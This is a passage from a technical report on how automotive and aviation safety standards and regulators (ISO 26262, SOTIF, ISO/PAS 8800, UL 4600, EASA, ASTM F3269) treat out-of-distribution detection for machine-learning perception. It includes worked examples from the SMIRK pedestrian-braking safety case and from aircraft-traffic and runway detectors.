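| Same car brakes hard for nothing, with traffic behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Driverless taxi misses a pedestrian in a city | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

With a driver on board, a false alarm gets a much stricter grade than a miss. Both grades depend on the engineers' judgment. If they decided that pedestrians are on the road ahead for less than 1% of driving time, the sum for a missed pedestrian would drop to 6, which requires no ASIL. If they thought people usually survive being hit from behind, ghost braking would drop to ASIL C. The milder grade for a miss also depends on an attentive driver, which Uber's car in Tempe did not have. Without a driver, a miss is as serious as a false alarm, so the designer can no longer make the system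 safer just by making it brake less readily.

For an ASIL D hazard, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. That target has no obvious counterpart for perception. A camera system at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a network that misreads one frame in a thousand makes 36 errors an hour. Most of these errors are harmless because the next frame corrects them, but nobody can express them as a hardware failure rate.

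The standard's software methods also fit machine learning poorly. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, counts 75 risk-reduction techniques in the software part of the standard. For an ASIL D hazard, roughly two in three either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. One of these is fault injection, in which testers corrupt a value in the program and check whether the system handles the error. Corrupting one of a network's millions of weights reveals very little, and testers cannot try every combination. A possible substitute is to run the same image several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and see how much the outputs vary.

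### When nothing has malfunctioned

Suppose three cars each misread a foggy stop sign as "speed limit 30" and drive through the junction. In the first, a memory fault has changed a weight in the network. In the second, a programmer has accidentally swapped the red and blue colour channels. In the third, the hardware and code work as designed, but the training set contained no fog. ISO 26262 covers the first two failures but not the third, because the third car's hardware and code have no fault to repair.

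The designers intended the network to read signs, but nobody can write that intention down precisely enough to check the network against it and show that a misreading departs from the design. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* that no complete definition of a pedestrian exists in terms of pixels. Engineers can test a brake controller line by line against its specification, but a sign-reading network has a large set of examples instead of such a specification.

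ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with functions that are inadequate for the situations they meet, and with misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. It leaves out deliberate attacks. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
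|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean stop sign in daylight | A stop sign against low sun, which the model misread in testing |
| Unknown | A stop sign with an odd sticker, which nobody tested and the model reads correctly | A speed sign reflected in a shop window, which nobody thought of and the model obeys |

For a known hazardous scenario, engineers can improve the function, restrict the ODD or add a backup, and then test the result. They have to find unknown hazardous scenarios before they can do this, so they drive and simulate as many different situations as time and budget allow. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous group until the remaining risk is acceptable. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard, of which 47 help to find weaknesses and foreseeable misuse and 56 help to test the system and estimate the remaining risk.

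Showing that hazardous surprises are rare takes a lot of driving. If they occur at an average rate of p per kilometre, the chance of meeting none in n kilometres is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that surprises are rarer than one per million kilometres, a team must drive three million kilometres without one. The result applies only to the software tested, on roads and in weather like those in the test.

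A monitor can trigger a fallback in a scenario that no engineer foresaw, and engineers can use its logged alarms to decide where to look next. But a scenario unknown to the engineers may still look familiar to the model, as with the ordinary 30 sign that it reads as 80. Henriksson links the four groups to the four outcomes of an OOD detector, which lets the car operate only on inputs it classes as safe. This works only to the extent that the hazardous inputs are the unfamiliar ones.

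### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 is not specific to machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both earlier standards to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

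The specification covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" in AI components. An output insufficiency is an answer that is not good enough even though nothing is broken, such as a sign misread in fog. Engineers trace how such an answer could lead to harm, derive requirements for the model, and choose metrics and thresholds for judging whether the model meets them. They must also consider the architecture around the model, including redundancy.

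The specification covers data in much more depth than the older standards. It gives a dataset its own life cycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. If the ODD permits fog, for example, the team would write a requirement for foggy images and check that the finished dataset meets it. The manufacturer also plans how to collect data from the road after release, and it then evaluates new risks and periodically re-examines the safety argument. The specification also has a section on retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying the model.

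In the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024, Annex G covers architectural and development measures. It has subsections on "Out of distribution data and its mitigation", distributional shift, and monitoring of a changing environment. ISO labels the annex "informative", so a manufacturer can conform without adopting its measures, including OOD detection. No heading in the binding clauses mentions OOD detection. The closest is "Technical safety measures", in the clause on operation.

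ISO writes in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer has to build its own safety argument instead. Manufacturers don't have to use OOD detection, but one whose argument relies on a detector has to show that the detector works. The specification applies to AI used as a safety mechanism as well as to AI that performs the main function, so an autoencoder that guards a pedestrian detector needs its own requirements, data and tests.

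UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL, takes a similar approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. First published in 2020, it requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it doesn't dictate the technology. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold. For example, if the case assumes that a monitor rejects one frame in 1,000 but the logs show one in 200, either the driving conditions or the monitor has changed, and the engineers have to revisit the safety case.

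### SMIRK: a safety case with an OOD detector

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK to work through a complete, public safety case for a machine-learning component. It runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as possible. It covers a rural road with clear lane markings, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

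Radar scans the road ahead. If the car will reach an object in less than four seconds, a camera image goes to a network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible cases such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full power only if all these checks agree.

The fallback in this design is to do nothing and leave the driver in charge. The autoencoder runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, and its alarm cancels the braking. This can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed, and each false alarm cancels braking for a real pedestrian the network had detected.

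The team wrote a requirement for each hazard. To prevent misses, the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios. To prevent ghost braking, it must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This makes OOD detection itself a safety requirement, with numerical limits that apply to the component as a whole. The team adapted many of those limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection rather than calculating them from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

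The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road changed the reconstruction error too little to stand out from the background. They then cropped the image to the detected object and stretched the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This worked for objects, but the autoencoder no longer receives most of the scene, so a separate mechanism has to detect when the car leaves its ODD. The team also switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person.

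The training images showed a few cylinders and three adults in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not developed the model then used 208,884 images to test it on figures that were not in the training images: a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
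| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid and brought the rate well under the limit. It removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, some of which were badly placed boxes around real people. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, about nine for every false detection it removed. All of these correct detections were within 50 metres of the car, where the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927.

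Of those 2,762 lost detections, 2,546 were of the road worker. Presumably his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training set, in which case the autoencoder worked as designed. Every figure moved through the same set of scenarios, so he should appear within 50 metres about as often as the child did, in roughly 29,000 images. On that assumption, the system missed him in about 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit that it meets overall. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but with the autoencoder on, the system missed the road worker more often at close range.

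The team also judged the sequence results against a limit of 3%, although the written requirement allows two or more misses in no more than 1% of five-frame sequences. The network alone meets both limits. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences have two or more misses, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

The complete system performed better than expected from these figures. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the road worker, it always braked at the first opportunity. It avoided 23 collisions, and in the other two encounters the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It never braked for the geometric shapes in 13 other runs, and repeating the scenarios with slightly different numbers produced the same outcomes. Four runs with the road worker are still very few to test for an error that affects perhaps one image in eleven, especially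 because SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the autoencoder has rejected it.

The safety case also leaves doubts about performance on real roads, because cubes and pyramids are poor stand-ins for deer, bin bags and shadows. The team acknowledges that its simulator offered very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. The requirement covers only false detections that look unlike the training data, so a life-size cardboard figure could pass every check and stop the car.

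### From a detector's threshold to a safety requirement

A safety engineer needs to know whether a detector makes the model good enough, which AUROC doesn't measure. Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's outlier detector, proposes measuring risk and coverage together. Risk is the error in the outputs the monitor accepts, and coverage is the share of outputs it accepts.

Henriksson and colleagues apply this to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. They compute a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel, using the network's output values and a separate mean and covariance for each class. The monitor accepts only the pixels whose distance is below a threshold ε. With P(ε) as the predictions on those pixels and L(ε) as their correct labels:

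risk(ε) = 1 − |P(ε) ∩ L(ε)| / |P(ε) ∪ L(ε)|

coverage(ε) = accepted pixels / labelled pixels

The fraction in the risk formula is called intersection over union. For a single class, it is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to that class, divided by the sum of those pixels, the ones it wrongly included and the ones it missed. Suppose the network labels 88 road pixels correctly, wrongly labels 6 others as road and misses 6. The risk is 1 − 88/100 = 0.12. If the monitor rejects 30 of these 100 pixels, including 8 of the wrong ones, then 66 correct and 4 wrong pixels remain. The risk falls to 1 − 66/70 ≈ 0.06 and the coverage to 0.70.

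Repeating this for every threshold gives a curve of risk against coverage, and a requirement becomes a region that the curve must enter. In an example from the thesis, the component must reach an intersection over union of 95% (a risk of at most 0.05) with a coverage of at least 0.50. Without a monitor, the network has a risk of about 0.12 and fails. With a threshold tight enough to lower the risk to 0.05, the coverage is 0.62 and the network passes. If the requirement were 98%, no threshold would be tight enough. The engineers would have to improve the model, shrink the ODD or renegotiate the requirement, and it is useful to know this before building the rest of the car around the component.

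The example makes the method look better than it is, because the curve comes from the images on which the network trained. For a harder test, Henriksson and colleagues tested three networks, all trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, on other datasets from Germany, the United States and Israel. They assumed a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%. Rejecting distant pixels greatly reduced the risk even on unseen datasets, but it also reduced coverage. The biggest problem was inconsistent labelling, which hurt the networks' performance more than differences in where the images came from. Some images that seem to show unfamiliar roads may therefore only have been labelled under another company's rules.

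The team also counts a dataset as in-distribution if some threshold satisfies both requirements. This definition is closer to the model's scope than to the usual meaning of "in-distribution", and it is arguably the better test for a safety case.

The method has a gap because coverage treats all pixels alike, and a pedestrian 50 metres away occupies very few of them. A monitor could reject every pedestrian in the scene, keep the road and the sky, and still meet a 50% coverage requirement. Engineers would need separate limits for the classes that matter most, and a rule for what the car does about rejected pixels. Henriksson also warns that the requirements are for research only, that detectors which work on small images do not always transfer to realistic scenes, and that any tuning has to be repeated for each new version of the network. Repeating it is considerable work for a manufacturer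 that updates its cars every few weeks.

### Self-certification, type approval and the UN rules

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car's design before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can buy cars afterwards and test them. These standards don't limit how often a driverless car may misread a scene, and they don't require an OOD detector. The closest requirement is NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which has track tests for both of SMIRK's hazards. The car must stop for a pedestrian dummy and must not brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road. Passing shows that the system handles those set scenes, but it is little evidence that the system will handle a new one.

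The main federal control comes later, through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it for free, and NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The legal meaning of "defect" is wider than ISO 26262's "malfunction", which is why Waymo had to recall cars that misjudged work zones even though no part had failed. Recalls press manufacturers to detect unfamiliar scenes, but only after something has gone wrong on a public road. States can act earlier by requiring permits, as California does.

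Before selling a new vehicle type in the European Union, a manufacturer must submit it to a national approval authority, which examines the documents and has the vehicle tested. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for such vehicles to this approval process. In 2022 the European Commission adopted rules for fully automated vehicles, initially for small production runs. Under these rules, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle, and the automated driving system must recognize when the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD) no longer hold and respond safely.

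That is a duty to monitor the ODD, which is easier than detecting OOD inputs. A rain sensor, a map and a clock can show that a car is outside the weather, area or hours it is designed for, but not that a lorry has shed an unfamiliar load on a dry, mapped road at noon.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes the text as a global technical regulation drawn up by China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Countries that vote for such a regulation agree to begin the process of adopting it, but it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law, so the January 2027 date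 will not determine when many of them must comply. China is already drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

A second report, Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), lists the main duties. Manufacturers must have audited safety processes for the whole life of the system, test it credibly, and provide structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also fit a data recorder, and monitor and report how the system performs in service. The structured evidence is close to a safety case, so the UN rules would bring into law much of what UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 describe. But a manufacturer could monitor a fleet's performance over time by counting crashes, near misses and traffic violations, without an onboard component that checks whether the model can handle the next frame.

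## What aviation regulators require of machine learning

Under European aviation guidance, anyone who puts a trained model in an aircraft should include the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in the model's requirements. The UN car rules leave this open. The guidance isn't binding yet, and it adds to a much older system that regulators designed for mechanical failures and human-written software.

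### How aviation grades failures

An aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a design. The main regulators are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure condition by its effect. For large aircraft, the grade sets a target probability for the failure condition and a design assurance level for the software involved.

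| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Below 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | Below 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

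The strictest target, one failure in a billion flight hours, comes from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. That gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Small aircraft have looser targets.

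Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by testing. By the 3/p rule that applies to test driving, this would require three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but software doesn't wear out. DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software since 2011, therefore sets levels of rigour for development instead of a failure rate. Software at a higher level has to meet more objectives, and someone other than the developer has to check more of them.

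### Why tracing code to requirements fails for a trained network

Most of this rigour depends on traceability. Engineers break each system requirement into more detailed software requirements until a programmer can turn them into code. For example, a rule that suppresses traffic warnings below 300 feet becomes a comparison between the measured height and 300 feet. Engineers then check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code serves a requirement, because a line that serves none may do something nobody intended.

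In a trained network, the code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on millions of weights. Nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues write in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that the intended behaviour is inferred from data by the training algorithm, "rather than being specified and programmed".

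Coverage tests are inadequate for the same reason. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A network makes few explicit decisions, and processing a single image runs nearly every line of its code. A team could therefore reach almost full coverage with one image and learn very little about how the network will handle other images.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software. Daedalean's network for spotting other aircraft labelled a traffic cone a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a part with a similar triangular shape. A code review would miss this mistake, because the network could make it even if the code met every coding objective in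 DO-178C.

### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a development process that looks for evidence in the data and the training as well as in the code. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the component's requirements and define its operational design domain (ODD).
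2. They collect and label data, check that the data represent the ODD, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the network design, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train candidate models and pick one using the validation set.
5. They test that model on data it has not seen.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing its weights with less precision.
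7. They test the converted model on that hardware.
8. Independent reviewers check that the data were right and that the team used them properly.
9. Engineers verify the component against its original requirements.

The aim is a statistical guarantee that the model will perform about as well in flight as it did in development:

average error in operation < average error in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks as the data grow. For a test set of n independent images and an error between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.015. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would take about 230 million images. Both values of ε are far larger than 10⁻⁹, so the safety argument can't rely on the network alone.

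The guarantee also holds only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the images in the test set. If the aircraft flies into conditions the data didn't cover, the inequality no longer applies, however large the test set was. An OOD detector is meant to check for this during flight, which is why Cima and colleagues call it an "essential component" of learning assurance.

Checking the stated limits of the ODD is only part of that job. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a model used during take-off. The component containing the model should work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, but the engineers restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above because there is too little data from airfields below sea level.

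| Input | What is wrong with it | Result of a range check |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Outside the ODD of the whole component | Rejected |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Inside the component's ODD but outside the model's | Rejected, so the component needs another method here |
| Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft | A data error has moved it inside the ODD | Accepted |
| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with the response expected at Mach 0.225 | The ODD description lacks a parameter that matters | Accepted |

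The last input is the hardest, because engineers can't set a limit for a parameter they didn't think of. They may also set a limit too tightly. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a range check with that limit would reject ordinary cargo flights until somebody corrected the ODD.

### The monitoring objectives in Concept Paper Issue 02

EASA turned these ideas into numbered objectives in a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2). The examples in the table are illustrative.

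| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for an aircraft-spotting camera |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements that include ODD monitoring, performance monitoring and "detection of OoD input data" | The component shall flag images taken through a fogged lens |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Check height, time of day and brightness |
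| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | Flag an aircraft that seems to jump two kilometres in a second |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence in the output stays at the specified level | Flag a detection with a confidence of 0.4 |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for an added layer of protection | Add a conventional collision-avoidance system |

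DA-02 is the only one of these objectives that mentions OOD inputs. EXP-05 covers the ODD, including the distribution of the inputs, so range checks are not enough. An applicant would have to look for drift as well as for unusual single inputs. EASA expects at least part of this monitoring to happen on the ground, using recorded flight data. EXP-08 includes the results of all this monitoring in the list of data to record.

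None of these objectives sets a detection rate, and EASA doesn't suggest a method for meeting EXP-05 or EXP-06. An applicant has to derive that rate from its own safety assessment and persuade EASA that it is high enough.

EXP-07 depends on the network's confidence matching its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the detections given a confidence of 70% should be correct. Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks often don't meet this condition, although engineers can correct the confidence figures afterwards. They also note that a network can learn to estimate its uncertainty only for data like its training data. The confidence check is therefore least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, and it can't replace the input check in EXP-05.

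The applicant addresses SRM-01 last, after planning everything else. The need for an added layer of protection grows with the AI's autonomy and the importance of the function. For a companion objective, SRM-02, EASA suggests monitoring the model's output and switching to a traditional backup, or letting the user turn the function off. EASA allows this layer to make up for gaps in learning assurance or in the explanation of the model's behaviour, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

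Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept only machine-learning components that contain no level A or B items. Applicants may not lower the level of an item inside the component by citing protections around it. Levels A and B usually correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures, so this rule excludes models whose errors could cause either.

### An OOD detector in a safety assessment

Daedalean's traffic detector uses a 12-megapixel camera on the aircraft's nose. Conventional software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, a neural network searches each tile for other aircraft, and a conventional tracking program joins detections from successive frames into tracks. The system's warnings matter because it can find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which ordinary collision-avoidance equipment would miss.

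Cima and colleagues graded the system's failures for two uses. In one, it advises a pilot, who also looks out of the window. In the other, it supplies its output to a fully autonomous aircraft. A threat is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System stops working and gives a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| System stops working and gives a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
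| System stops working without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops working without a warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| System gives misleading information that nobody notices | Major, or hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

When an unfamiliar scene causes the network to fail, an OOD alarm provides a warning where there would otherwise be none. For a pilot with a threat nearby, the warning lowers the failure's severity rating from hazardous to minor. For an autonomous aircraft, the rating falls only from catastrophic to hazardous, because nobody on board can take over the lookout.

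Daedalean keeps its fault tree, the diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures, confidential. Invented numbers can still show how the calculation works. Let r be the number of blinding scenes per flight hour, c the chance that a threat is present at the time, and m the share of blinding scenes the monitor misses. The autonomous aircraft then has to meet three limits:

no warning, no threat: r · m ≤ 10⁻⁷

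no warning, threat present: r · c · m ≤ 10⁻⁹

warning given, threat present: r · c · (1 − m) ≤ 10⁻⁷

Suppose r and c are both one in 1,000. To meet the limit for failures without a warning and without a threat, the monitor may miss at most one blinding scene in 10,000. The system cannot meet the limit for failures with a warning and a threat present, because even with a perfect monitor, a hazardous failure would occur once every million hours, ten times too often. If better training data made blinding scenes ten times rarer, the system could just meet that limit, and the monitor could miss one scene in 1,000. The best detector in Sun and colleagues' comparison missed more than a quarter of OOD images with standard training. A monitor in flight gets many frames of each scene, which helps, but it may miss them all because they are similar.

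False alarms count against the same limit because they also make the function unavailable. If c is one in 1,000, the limit allows one warned loss in 10,000 flight hours, or one in 36 million outputs at one output a second. A designer would presumably wait for several alarms in a row before declaring the function lost, which delays the warning.

The tracking program depends on the OOD detector too. Suppose the network misses a visible aircraft in one frame out of 100. If its errors are independent, it will miss the aircraft in five successive frames once in ten billion attempts, and the tracker can easily bridge shorter gaps. But if the errors come from an unfamiliar background, the network will probably miss the aircraft in all five frames. Cima and colleagues make the same distinction and want designers to minimize errors caused by missing data, since these come in runs.

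For the detector itself, they propose several monitors. The simplest compare altitude, speed, location and time of day with the ODD. Others measure brightness, contrast and entropy, preferably in each part of the image, because the sun may overexpose one corner while the rest looks normal. A dark image that has been brightened passes the brightness check but may still lack the detail of a picture taken in good light.

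An image tile has 786,432 colour values, far too many for most statistical tests, so a monitor first has to reduce them to a few numbers. An unusual image can still have ordinary values for all of these numbers. An autoencoder can capture more of the image, but its summary is harder to interpret. Whatever the method, the applicant should estimate the probability that it fails to detect OOD data.

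Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracker and the OOD monitor should together get a high assurance level. The pilot's version has failures graded hazardous, which would normally require level B, and the autonomous version would require level A. As graded, neither version appears to qualify for approval under the initial limits that EASA later set in Issue 02.

### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

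Under ASTM F3269, a standard from the American organization ASTM International, designers may use a complex function they can't fully assure, such as a neural network, if they surround it with three components they can assure. A safety monitor checks for danger, a switch takes control away from the complex function, and a recovery function brings the aircraft back to a safe state. An appendix applies the same design to a human pilot, with a system that takes over from the pilot to prevent a crash into terrain.

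Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a neural network to locate the centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program's output differs too much from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers called the autoencoder "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it for safety. They needed it less because the navigation system could directly measure how far the aircraft was from the centreline.

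In such a design, the monitor has to act while the aircraft still has room to stop, even if the network might still correct itself. An aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s² after half a second needs 30 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft comes within 30 metres of the edge along its path.

Cima and colleagues doubt that the approach works in general. A taxiing aircraft can stop (although a runway is a bad place to stop), but an aircraft in the air needs a recovery function that can fly it. Even a perfect monitor only reports failures without making them less frequent. The monitor may also have to be as complex as the function it checks. For example, it would have to detect aircraft itself to find any that the traffic detector missed. In that case, they argue, engineers would do better to put the effort into the main function.

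Their objections are convincing for traffic detection but much weaker for taxiing. Runtime assurance works best when a simple, independent measurement can reveal the danger and the aircraft can quickly reach a safe state. During the project, EASA had not recognized the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. The backup suggested under SRM-02 has a very similar structure, but EASA treats it as an addition to learning assurance, not a substitute for it.

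### What is in force and what is still proposed

The failure categories and their targets are in force, and both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C as a way to comply. Issue 02 is guidance that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed, but EASA may apply its contents to a particular aircraft through a project document called a certification review item.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the NPA as the first of two stages, open for comment for three months. According to EASA, the NPA responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and should later allow AI to be used in more areas of aviation.

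EASA's summary of the proposal doesn't mention OOD inputs. DA-02 and EXP-05 will probably remain in some form, since EASA wrote Issue 02 as a basis for rulemaking. But if the final rules required only a check of the ODD's stated limits, an applicant could comply with a monitor that accepts the two bad inputs that pass the range check in the take-off example.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, in which a person may be far away or absent. The announcement does not mention OOD inputs either, though they matter most at Level 3. For example, a failure without a warning can be catastrophic in Daedalean's autonomous aircraft.

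EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The rules to be amended include those on air taxis, aircrew, air traffic control and airports, according to the EASA terms of reference. The second proposal had apparently not appeared by early September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asian and Pacific regulators and listed only the first. In the same paper, EASA advises regulators to ask applicants how they will detect drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

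The FAA has published less detail than EASA. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than numbered objectives. The FAA wants to work within existing safety rules, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. An applicant can test learned AI before approval, but learning AI would need continual reassessment.

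One industry standard could eventually serve both regulators. A joint committee of the American engineering society SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues, whose work on the ODD is part of the basis for the standard, expect it to adopt their categories of data, including inputs that satisfy every stated limit but still don't belong. The committee was still drafting when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no finished edition, but this is only weak evidence that the standard is unfinished, because the paper mainly lists EASA's own work.

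## Runway and landing-pad detection: two tests of monitors

EASA leaves a monitor's detection rate to the applicant. Two experiments show what fairly simple monitors can achieve. One uses synthetic pictures of runways, and the other uses a drone flying over a landing pad.

### The landing cone and the detector

A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. Dario and colleagues tested the first step, in which a network draws a box around the runway. This step has to be precise because, on a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*).

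The operational design domain (ODD) has four conditions: the runway has distinctive painted markings, no part of it is hidden, it is daytime with clear weather, and the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. Six ranges define the cone.

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° below horizontal |
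| Sideways path angle | Up to 4° to either side |
| Roll | Up to 10° to either side |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose down |
| Yaw | Up to 10° to either side |

The team trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast version of a common object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 images of five others. They kept the runways separate because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have made the model look better than it was. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, one runway per image.

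A predicted box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.7, a stricter threshold than the 0.5 used in most studies. One missed runway or false box made the whole image count as an error. By this standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

### Three monitors in series

The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. It can't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records. The second checks the four image statistics: brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

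The third monitor uses the detector's internal features. During development, the team recorded the list of numbers z that the network produced just before its output, for every correct detection in the training set. They grouped similar lists and stored the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. These limits define a box in feature space, and in operation the rule is:

alarm if z lies outside every box

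The table shows the published safety measures as shares of all test images, followed by two percentages calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
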